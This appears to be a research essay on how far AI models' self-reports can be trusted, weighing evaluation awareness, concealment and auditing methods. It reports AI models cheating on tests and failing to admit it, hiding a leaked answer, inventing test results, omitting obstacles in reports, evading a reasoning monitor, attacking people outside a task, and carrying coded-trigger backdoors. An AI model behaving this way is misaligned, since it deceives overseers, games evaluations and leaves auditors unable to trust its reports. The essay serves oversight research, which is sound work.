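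Suppose a model has the correct information in a share k of cases and conceals it in a share h of those. Ignoring lucky guesses, it reports accurately in a share k(1 − h) of cases. A small model with k = 0.3 and h = 0 is accurate 30% of the time, as is a large model with k = 0.9 and h = 2/3. Halving the large model's rate of concealment would double its accuracy to 60%, while the small model has no concealment to reduce. A method that makes models more honest could therefore distinguish these two models, even though their raw accuracy is the same.

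### Detecting tests at different model sizes

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A strategic model would need something like it to identify when a false answer would be useful. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured this ability in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers ran each model on a set of 203 prompts, some written to resemble tests and some to resemble ordinary use. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the ordinary prompts from those for the test prompts and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting direction, v, served as a probe. They then ran the model on 400 other prompts and scored each one by how far its activations lay along v.

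They summarised the scores with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5. For each model, they recorded the distance |AUROC − 0.5| at the layer with the best probe. They report that this distance follows a power law, aNᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling in size multiplies it by 2ᵇ. The paper gives no value for b.

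The law can't hold indefinitely, because the distance has a maximum of 0.5. It also rests on fewer models than the 15 in the headline. The paper names only ten models in the four families it uses for the trend, so the 15 probably include the Qwen2.5 models that the researchers left out of the main analysis. Evaluation awareness did not rise with size in those models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's earlier exposure to benchmark data, but leaving the family out makes the trend look more general than it is.

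Choosing the best layer also favours deeper models, as it did in the experiments on finding the disturbed sentence. A probe may also respond to the wording of test prompts even if the model does not treat them as tests. The best probe in Gemma 3 27B was at layer 3, early enough to raise this suspicion. A simple classifier that uses only the text would show how much of the signal comes from wording, but the paper does not include one.

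Even a perfect probe would show only that a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use. The paper presents its law as a way to forecast deceptive behaviour, but the experiment gave the models no opportunity to deceive anyone and did not ask them about their dispositions. Its results are evidence about one condition for strategic misreporting, not about how often models misreport.

### Evaluation awareness in the newest models

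Developers now see the same ability at work in models without using probes. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to being tested or refused to continue in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. The two tests differ, so the percentages don't measure how quickly the ability grew.

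Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its safety tests, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are between successive releases, which differ in training and possibly in size.

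A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion affects behaviour by having an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's system card hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

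When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5, the model spoke less about being tested and, in some cases, misbehaved more, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. This would still mislead an evaluator, even though the model would not be trying to fool anyone.

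OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction when they compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

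Success seems to have depended more on how a model interpreted the test's purpose than on whether it noticed the test. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded in only 22.8% of attempts where it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

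This is some evidence that models try to do what they think an evaluator wants, though they often guessed wrong. Strategic misreporting would require little more than that, and the answer an evaluator hopes for is much easier to guess with a question such as "Do you have hidden goals?" OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

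### Does honesty fall with size?

More capable models could still be less honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) cites several earlier studies suggesting that models become more inclined to deceive as they gain parameters or use more computation on an answer, but in its own experiments, reasoning made models more honest.

The models faced dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered at once or first reasoned for up to 64 sentences. They included Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion.

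When the models answered without reasoning first, they preferred the honest option about 80% of the time, though less often when honesty meant a greater loss. Reasoning made honest answers more likely at every model size, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations turned many deceptive answers honest but few honest answers deceptive.

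If the models were deceiving strategically, more time to reason should have made them better at it, so the result is weak evidence against strategic misreporting. But it concerns the advice a model gives a user, and the user would be the one deceiving a manager. A model that advises a user to be honest about a raise may still misdescribe itself.

Yuan and colleagues had another model read Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, cut off before it revealed a decision, and predict the recommendation. The predictions were about 97% correct when the recommendation was honest and 53% correct, close to chance, when it was deceptive. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons whichever way the model decided. An evaluator might therefore be unable to find the motive for a false self-report in a model's reasoning.

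AISI has tested whether models are honest about their own conduct. It put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, looking for cheating, defined as breaking a rule or taking a shortcut outside the limits of the task. All five cheated, and the stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones. When AISI asked about it, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

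Lack of access to its own actions is a poor explanation here, because a model's recent actions are normally still in its context. But a model may not classify a shortcut as cheating, and an accurate description of the shortcut that didn't call it wrong would not have counted as an admission. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It says its monitor may have missed some attempts at cheating, so the cheating figures are minimums.

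GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Leaving out an obstacle the model encountered makes its report misleading, but it is harder to tell whether the omission serves an aim, such as making the work look finished, or is just a habit of writing tidy summaries.

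### Models that hide being an AI

Asking a model what it is offers a cleaner test, because the model certainly has that information. In one experiment, 16 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner. The experimenter asked questions such as "How did you acquire your expertise?" and counted how often each model disclosed that it was an AI. Without a professional role, the models disclosed this almost every time.

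In the professional roles, disclosure ranged from 2.8% to 73.6% depending on the model. Size had no clear effect. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, disclosed 61.4% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 4.1%. In a statistical model of the answers, the identity of the language model improved the fit by 0.359 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this is less impressive than it looks because a separate label for each model also captures any differences due to size. Parameter count improved the fit by only 0.018.

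The experimenter then varied the instructions for the neurosurgeon role.

| Instruction added to the role | Share of answers disclosing an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7% |
| A statement that the model is role-playing | 13.7% |
| Always prioritise honesty | 28.3% |
| If asked about your true nature, answer honestly | 65.8% |

Instruction-following explains these models' false answers better than strategic misreporting does. The models do misreport strategically by a loose definition, because they know that they are AIs and answer falsely to keep up the role. But that aim comes from the operator, and one sentence permitting them to disclose that they are AIs removes more than half of the concealment. A model that hid its nature for its own reasons would have less cause to stop when the operator allowed it to.

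The same explanation fits the reasoning models in the experiment. The version of Qwen3 235B trained to reason disclosed 24.1% of the time across the professional roles, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. But in the neurosurgeon role, permission to disclose raised the reasoning version's rate from 10.5% to 91.0%. It seems to have been better at doing what its instructions implied, whether they favoured hiding or disclosing, rather than more inclined to hide.

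When given permission to disclose, one of the Llama 4 models disclosed slightly less, and about a third of all answers still kept up the role. Some models may have given more weight to the instruction to be a neurosurgeon than to the permission. The answers that kept up the role are a reason to test further instructions, but they aren't evidence of a hidden motive.

### Teaching models to admit what they hide

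If a model knows something and conceals it, training it to be honest should bring the information out. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

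They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to plan a day trip for a user while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. In another, it had to book flights for visitors but use only American Airlines, even though that cost far more. The objective and an order to keep it confidential were in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. None of the training conversations had involved hidden objectives.

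Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it had goals beyond helping the user. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of admissions that were true) and recall R (the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so it scored 0. After the training, the average score was 0.98. That score corresponds to a recall of roughly 96%, since false admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases without a hidden objective.

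The model revealed less about what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details, asked four questions in a row, and repeated the interview ten times. They counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of the interviews. By this measure, the trained model gave 28 to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model gave none. When the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning, the results held on three of the four tasks.

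Li and colleagues found that training a model to admit its mistakes worked far better when the model also learned to produce those mistakes. When they trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation, it revealed no details on any task.

The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues collected difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted its beliefs, mostly eliminated the effect on hidden objectives. Training it to call the same answers true restored much of the effect. So the model seems to have learned something about reporting its own beliefs, not just a habit of confessing.

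These experiments, which induced concealment deliberately, show that a model can have information, deny having it, and then reveal it after unrelated training. They are much weaker evidence about trained dispositions, because the objective was in the prompt, where any reader could find it. In a variant, Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks and questioned a separately trained copy about the transcripts. The copy did somewhat worse, but still far better than the original, so it could report an objective without having pursued it.

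Li and colleagues acknowledge that objectives learned in training may behave differently, and that a model may learn to pursue a goal it cannot put into words. Honesty training could not reveal such a goal. They also note that the model was instructed to keep its objective secret, so it would confess more if it became worse at following instructions. Its compliance with system instructions that conflicted with a user's request did fall, from 72% to 61%. They think this probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

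The study shows how much models from different developers can vary before any honesty training, though it does not compare model sizes. Under plain questioning, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details, while GPT-4.1 disclosed none. A reader comparing model tiers or companies could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of capability.

### How much concealment could explain

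The closest thing to direct evidence of a model concealing what it knows comes from Anthropic's April 2026 examination of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model found the answer to a numerical problem in a database it was not supposed to read, and gave a result without saying it had seen the answer. A tool that translates activations into words rendered the model's internal state as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* also reports a case in which features for concealment were active while the model described covering its tracks as harmless tidying.

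This kind of evidence can separate concealment from ignorance because it does not depend on what the model says. However, the translation could be wrong, and Anthropic called such concealment extremely rare. Anthropic was also fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated goal. In addition, the model was hiding something it had just done, which is easier for it to know than how often it does such things.

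Contradictions between a model's words and actions are weaker evidence of strategic misreporting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used simulations to recreate the situation in which a security incident occurred during an AISI test. Claude Mythos 5 often attacked people outside its task, even in versions of the simulation where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. It may have been making excuses for something it knew to be wrong, but it may also have confabulated, or reasoned differently when acting than when answering a question. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

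Strategic misreporting is a poor general explanation for the inaccurate self-reports in earlier experiments. A model has no obvious reason to hide how heavily it weighs ceiling height when it chooses a condo for Macbeth, yet most of the Qwen3 models reported such preferences inaccurately. Moving the training to earlier layers made the 14B model's reports more faithful, which suggests that limited access to its preferences had made them less accurate. Three of Weckauff and colleagues' six harmful models also picked the description of a misaligned system, which a model trying to conceal its harmfulness would be unlikely to do.

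Concealment is a more plausible explanation when the truth is unflattering. It could explain why models predict less misconduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, but so could a prior about how an assistant should behave, which requires no hidden knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's checks for such knowledge in ordinary models found nothing that generally elicited it, but the checks could not fully distinguish ignorance from concealment, because a model that consistently hid its record would have produced the same results.

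There is also little sign that concealment increases with model size. Neither cheating in AISI's tests nor disclosure in the persona experiment tracked capability or size. The best argument for an increase is that newer models detect tests more readily, and larger models in some open families may too. Concealment probably explains some misleading reports about recent actions but, so far, few of the inaccurate reports about trained dispositions.

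Distinguishing strategic misreporting from ignorance and from a trained habit of denial would require models of several sizes from one family, with known traits, half of them undesirable and half neutral. Researchers could first train a probe to check that information about the trait is present while the model answers. They would then tell the model in some conversations that its answer will decide whether it is retrained, and in others that nothing depends on its answer. A strategic model would deny the undesirable traits more often when the stakes were high, while the probe's reading stayed the same. An ignorant model would report inaccurately in both conditions, and a model with a trained habit of denial would deny the trait whatever the stakes.

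Honesty training like Li and colleagues' would add a second check, provided the trait came from fine-tuning and did not appear in the prompt. If the training improved reports greatly in large models and hardly at all in small ones, the large models had probably been withholding information. They might instead have learned more from the training, so researchers would also need to test neutral traits, which a model has no reason to conceal. Equal gains on both kinds of trait would suggest that the training improved reporting in general.

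The model would have to believe the stakes were real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found some of them weakening faster than expected. A model that suspects a test in nearly every run may give the same answers in high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. The experiment would then wrongly classify it as ignorant or merely trained to deny.

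## What an auditor of a larger model can use self-reports for

Auditors often have to judge models larger than any in the size comparisons. For example, the introspection adapters that improved with model size ran on models of at most 14 billion parameters. An auditor of a much larger model has to decide how much to rely on its self-reports without knowing whether the trend continues.

### How Anthropic uses self-reports in 2026

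Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, uses self-reports mainly to assess the model's welfare. An older Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each of 41 questions about subjects such as consciousness, autonomy and retirement. On questions about possible drawbacks of its situation, Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), and the average was 4.41, slightly above neutral. Anthropic staff also interviewed three instances that could read internal documents, and each rated its situation a 5.

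Anthropic combines these ratings with evidence that doesn't come from asking the model, such as signs of distress during training and the tasks the model chooses when it can. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview likewise lists Anthropic's methods as self-reports, behaviour and probes for emotion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.2, released in November. Other developers may do much less, and in *Claude Opus 5* thezvi regrets that they take model welfare far less seriously.

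Of Mythos 5.1's responses, 93.9% included a caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and 89.8% included a caveat that it lacked strong introspective abilities. Anthropic suggests that the model may have picked up these doubts from training data that discusses the problem, and does not attribute them to advanced self-awareness. All three instances with access to internal documents objected to this part of the draft. More interviews could not settle the disagreement, because a model could give the same answers whether it had learned to express doubt or had noticed a real problem.

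Self-reports play a smaller part in Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for dangerous tendencies. The assessment relies on about 4,100 simulated investigations of the model, monitoring of its use inside the company, reviews of training data, and readings of activations. To check for sandbagging, a grader model reviewed 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and scored none above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. These internal checks have gaps, though. An outside partner, rather than Anthropic, caught the new model reading files outside its test environment.

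Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions. The model called the draft accurate but listed some omissions. This is a model's opinion of a document rather than a self-report, and Anthropic describes it as an experimental source of assurance.

### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a single report:

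odds after the report = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often models with a trait report it, and the false-alarm rate is how often models without it do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model hides an ability. In *Introspection Adapters*, the adapter led models that hide abilities to claim some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, and other models in 15.8%. With those rates, the probability that the model hides an ability becomes

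after a claim: (0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 9.9%

after no claim: (0.05 × 0.670) / (0.05 × 0.670 + 0.95 × 0.842) ≈ 4.0%

If an auditor asked 1,000 such models one question each, about 17 of the 50 that hide an ability would claim to sandbag, and so would about 150 of the 950 that don't. A claim would therefore raise the probability that a model is hiding an ability from 5% to about 10%, and about nine in ten claims would be false. If a model made no claim, the probability would fall only slightly, to about 4%.

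False alarms make self-reports less reliable than missed admissions do. If every model that hid an ability admitted it and the false-alarm rate stayed at 15.8%, a model's claim to be hiding one would still have only a 25% chance of being true. With the actual hit rate of 33.0%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.7% for the claim to have an even chance of being true.

A high detection rate can mislead for the same reason. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe a method called Split Personality Training, which gives a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews its answers and marks them pass or fail. The method detected 96% of cases in an auditing exercise with Llama 3.3 70B. A fail would raise a prior probability of 5% to 83% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but only to 20% if that rate were 20%.

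### Repeated answers and denials

Repeated answers are weaker evidence than independent ones because they all come from the same weights, so whatever caused one false claim will probably cause others. If the answers were independent, five claims in a row would raise the probability that the claim is true from 5% to 68%, and ten would raise it to 99%. But with the introspection adapter, Kutsyk and Zieliński's French-switching model named a wrong behaviour almost every time. Blandfort and Pawar also got consistent answers when they repeated questions, although direct self-reports had almost no correlation with behaviour. Mythos 5.1's consistency across interviews, which averaged 7.53 out of 10, is therefore not evidence that its answers are true.

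Treating all of a model's answers as one observation is safer. Suppose a model claims to sandbag in 33 of 100 answers and the average for harmless models is 15.8. If the standard deviation among harmless models is 5 points, fewer than one in a thousand would reach 33. If it is 15 points, about one in eight would. To find out how much harmless models differ, the auditor has to test more of them, because asking the same model more questions doesn't measure that.

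A denial is even weaker evidence if the model may be concealing something. The table assumes that some share of the models that hide an ability can also avoid ever admitting it, and that the rest behave as in the calculation above.

| Share of hiding models that suppress every admission | Probability of hiding after a claim | Probability of hiding after no claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 4.0% |
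| Half | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All | 0% | 5.9% |

If half of the models with a harmful disposition conceal it, neither an admission nor a denial is much evidence. If all of them conceal it, a denial is slightly suspicious, because only harmless models ever claim to have the disposition. An auditor who can't estimate how many conceal it should leave the probability that a model has the disposition about where it was before the denial.

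### Matching the audit to the explanation

If self-reports mostly reflect priors, the auditor should compare the model's answer about itself with its answer about a generic AI assistant. Only a difference between the two could reveal anything particular to this model, and if the model reports a lower rate of misconduct for itself, that may just be the usual flattering bias. Blandfort and Pawar warn against treating "I would not" as reassurance.

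The measured behaviour of similar models is often a better guide than self-reports, but only for habits that models share. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behaviour of other models correlated with a model's own behaviour at 0.89 for reward hacking, 0.67 for sycophancy, 0.31 for demographic bias and −0.09 for breaking airline policy. An auditor who cares about the last two has to test the model itself. A much larger model might also differ from its predecessors on habits they all shared.

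An auditor who knows how other models behave can still learn a little more by showing the model the exact situations and asking what it would do. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, direct self-reports had a partial correlation of 0.04 with the model's behaviour (interval −0.06 to 0.14). When the model saw the test items, its predictions had a partial correlation of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), though careful reading of the items could explain this.

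Because models can confabulate, an auditor needs self-reports that are specific enough to test. "I can be too agreeable" fits almost any assistant, whereas "I add errors when someone asks me to fix spelling" takes a few minutes to check. Suppose a behavioural test catches 90% of models with the habit and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a self-report had already raised the probability of the habit from 5% to 9.9%, a positive test would raise it to 91%. Without the self-report, the same test result would raise it from 5% to 83%. Most of the confidence comes from the test, and the self-report is useful mainly for suggesting which test to run.

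A failed test doesn't always refute a self-report, because the report may omit the trigger. *Introspection Adapters* covers nine models that answer harmful requests written in a secret code but behave normally in plain text. Attackers can train such a model through a developer's own fine-tuning service, using data that looks harmless or unreadable. A summarising program turned the adapter's answers into five guesses per model, which included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time. None of the reports mentioned the code. An auditor who followed up with harmful requests in plain English would have seen refusals and might have dismissed a correct report.

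When no test is available, the auditor can look inside the model for signs that a report is grounded, for example by checking whether the same components drive the report and the behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence for a report, but low similarity only weak evidence against it. They suggest that an accurate report with low similarity may come from a model that confabulated and happened to be right.

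In some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words indicated that the model gave introspective answers while internally treating them as a rehearsed performance. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

When a model may be misreporting strategically, the auditor should give its denials little weight and look for evidence it does not control, most usefully logs of its actions. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told the user that its second strategy had won "decisively" in tests it had run. Activation readings indicated that the model knew it was inventing the result, but an auditor could have detected the invention without those readings because the session had no tool for running code.

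Written reasoning is a less reliable source. Mythos 5.1 is better than all but one earlier Claude model at following instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning. In a test where it had to carry out a harmful side task while a monitor read that reasoning, it did so undetected in 16 to 17% of attempts. Anthropic's search for sandbagging has a similar limit because it relied on signs in transcripts, and a careful model might leave none.

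Indirect questions may work on a model that avoids only explicit admissions. In a list experiment, the auditor asks the model how many statements on a list are true of it, then repeats the question with the sensitive statement removed. The difference between the two counts shows whether the model counted that statement as true, which neither count shows alone. Blandfort and Pawar tried this where direct reports had failed, and it recovered nothing. The model may not have known about the disposition, or it may have concealed it from indirect questions too.

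An auditor rarely knows which of the three explanations is right, but most of the advice is compatible. Checking an admission against behaviour makes sense under all of them. The advice differs mainly on denials, which carry some information if the model is merely unreliable and almost none if it is strategic. When the stakes are high, it is safer to assume the model is strategic.

### Calibrating on copies of the audited model

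All these calculations need a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and rates from a smaller model may not apply. In the Qwen3 comparison, adapter accuracy rose by about nine percentage points with each doubling in size. At that rate, accuracy would pass 100% at roughly 85 billion parameters, so the gains must shrink at some point, but the data don't show at what size. Kutsyk and Zieliński also found that changing the fine-tuning recipe can make a larger difference within one size than the whole trend across sizes.

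It is better to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on the audited model itself. The auditor, or the developer on the auditor's behalf, makes copies of the model and trains a known disposition into some of them. Other copies get the same amount of training on ordinary data or on an unrelated habit. Behavioural tests then confirm which copies have the disposition, since training does not always produce it. Someone who doesn't know which copy is which asks them all the same questions and scores the answers by a rule fixed beforehand. The hit rate is the share of copies given the disposition that report it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other copies that report it.

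How much a claim raises the odds depends on the scoring rule. Kutsyk and Zieliński count a question as a hit if any of five answers describes the behaviour, which is reasonable for someone looking for leads. But if answers were independent, this rule would raise the sandbagging rates from 33.0% and 15.8% to 86% and 58%, and a claim would multiply the odds by only 1.5 instead of 2.1. The auditor has to use the same rule for the real model and the copies.

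The number of copies tested limits how precisely an auditor can interpret a self-report. Suppose 12 of 20 copies trained to have a disposition report it, and so do 2 of 20 copies without it. A report then multiplies the odds that a model has the disposition by 6, which raises a 5% suspicion to 24%. But the 95% intervals are 39 to 78% for the hit rate and 3 to 30% for the false-alarm rate. With the least favourable ends of both intervals, the suspicion rises only to 6%, and with the most favourable, it rises to nearly 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1.7%, an auditor would need to test about 170 copies without the disposition and get no false alarms.

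That is expensive but possible for a developer, since the work on introspection adapters used hundreds of fine-tuned copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. An outside auditor would need permission to fine-tune the model, or would have to trust the developer to do it.

The rates also apply only to the kind of disposition planted. If the audited model might have learned to hide something, some copies should also be trained to deny their planted disposition. AuditBench, which offers a template, instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two training methods to stop the model from confessing.

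### Planted traits may be easier to report

The main weakness of calibration is that a disposition added last, by brief fine-tuning, may stand out more than one that developed over months of training. In *Introspection Adapters*, about 24% of answers named recently added behaviours, but only about 9% named behaviours already in the base model.

A calibration that used only recent traits could therefore overstate how strongly a report indicates an older trait. If the hit rate were 24% and the false-alarm rate 2%, a report would raise the auditor's estimate of the probability that the trait is present from 5% to 39%. If the true hit rate for an older trait were 9%, the estimate should rise only to 19%. The auditor would also lower the estimate too much when the model didn't report the trait, but by less than one percentage point.

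The bias can run the other way for traits that people expect of an assistant. Kutsyk and Zieliński's control model learned only to give thorough answers, which it already tended to do. Without any adapter, the model mentioned thoroughness on 55% of the questions. That report could come from a prior about how assistants behave as easily as from self-knowledge.

Auditors can make planted traits more realistic. In one part of the *Introspection Adapters* training set, only 6 to 15% of each model's 10,000 examples show the trait, and in another, models learn unrelated quirks alongside a harmful habit. Planting the trait before the later stages of post-training would match how an unwanted habit develops even more closely, but the auditor would have to repeat those stages for every copy.

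Developers could also calibrate self-reports on natural habits they have already measured. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were available in the files, and it used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Developers could ask the model how often it would disclose such a source and compare its answer with that figure, which would test a self-report about a habit that nobody planted. A set of such questions would be a useful check on results from planted traits. It would still favour habits that ordinary tests can find, whereas the auditor is most worried about the habits those tests miss.

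No version of the procedure works for a model's rating of how it feels, because nobody knows the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues make the same point about measures of grounding, which researchers can validate only where they know the truth. Researchers who interview models about their welfare will have to use methods that have proved accurate on behaviour and simpler internal states, and hope that they are also accurate on feelings.

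### Cheap leads or false assurance

Self-reports take little effort to collect and can be useful without being very accurate. In the example of 1,000 models, an auditor with time to investigate 167 could choose those that reported sandbagging and find about 17 of the 50 that hide an ability, compared with about 8 if the auditor chose at random.

Behavioural tests can also miss rare habits. A habit that appears once in 10,000 conversations has only a one-in-three chance of showing up in 4,000 test conversations. Asking a model sometimes predicts its behaviour better than testing it does. Blandfort and Pawar had a model invent new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then measured behaviour in those scenarios. It had an average correlation of 0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluation, compared with 0.24 for models' predictions of their own behaviour after seeing the real items.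 The invented scenarios did much better on extreme acts such as blackmail, with a correlation of 0.56.

Welfare is another reason to ask a model about its preferences. If the model has interests, its stated preferences may be one of the few ways to learn about them, and some of those preferences are easy to act on. Anthropic now consults versions of the model throughout post-training, partly because Claude models' responses have repeatedly included requests for more say in their circumstances.

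The case against using self-reports is that people will treat favourable answers as good news. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thezvi argues that relying on self-reports and internal signs of emotion risks optimising those measures instead of what they stand for. Claude Opus 5 had the best recent results on welfare and alignment tests, which thezvi takes mainly as a sign that it was the best test taker. Mythos 5.1 raised a related concern in its interviews, where it most consistently refused consent to training that shapes its self-reports.

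This objection is strongest when a developer trains on self-reports and also cites them as evidence. Training a model to stop admitting a habit can lower the hit rate without changing the habit, and the developer would see only that the admissions had stopped. Calibration would reveal the lower hit rate only if someone repeated it after the training.

Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. An auditor who follows up specific admissions and gives no credit for denials gets most of the leads that self-reports offer and little of the false assurance, but spends time on false alarms. A developer deciding whether to release a model has more reason to be strict, and should require the same behavioural evidence whether or not the model describes itself as safe.
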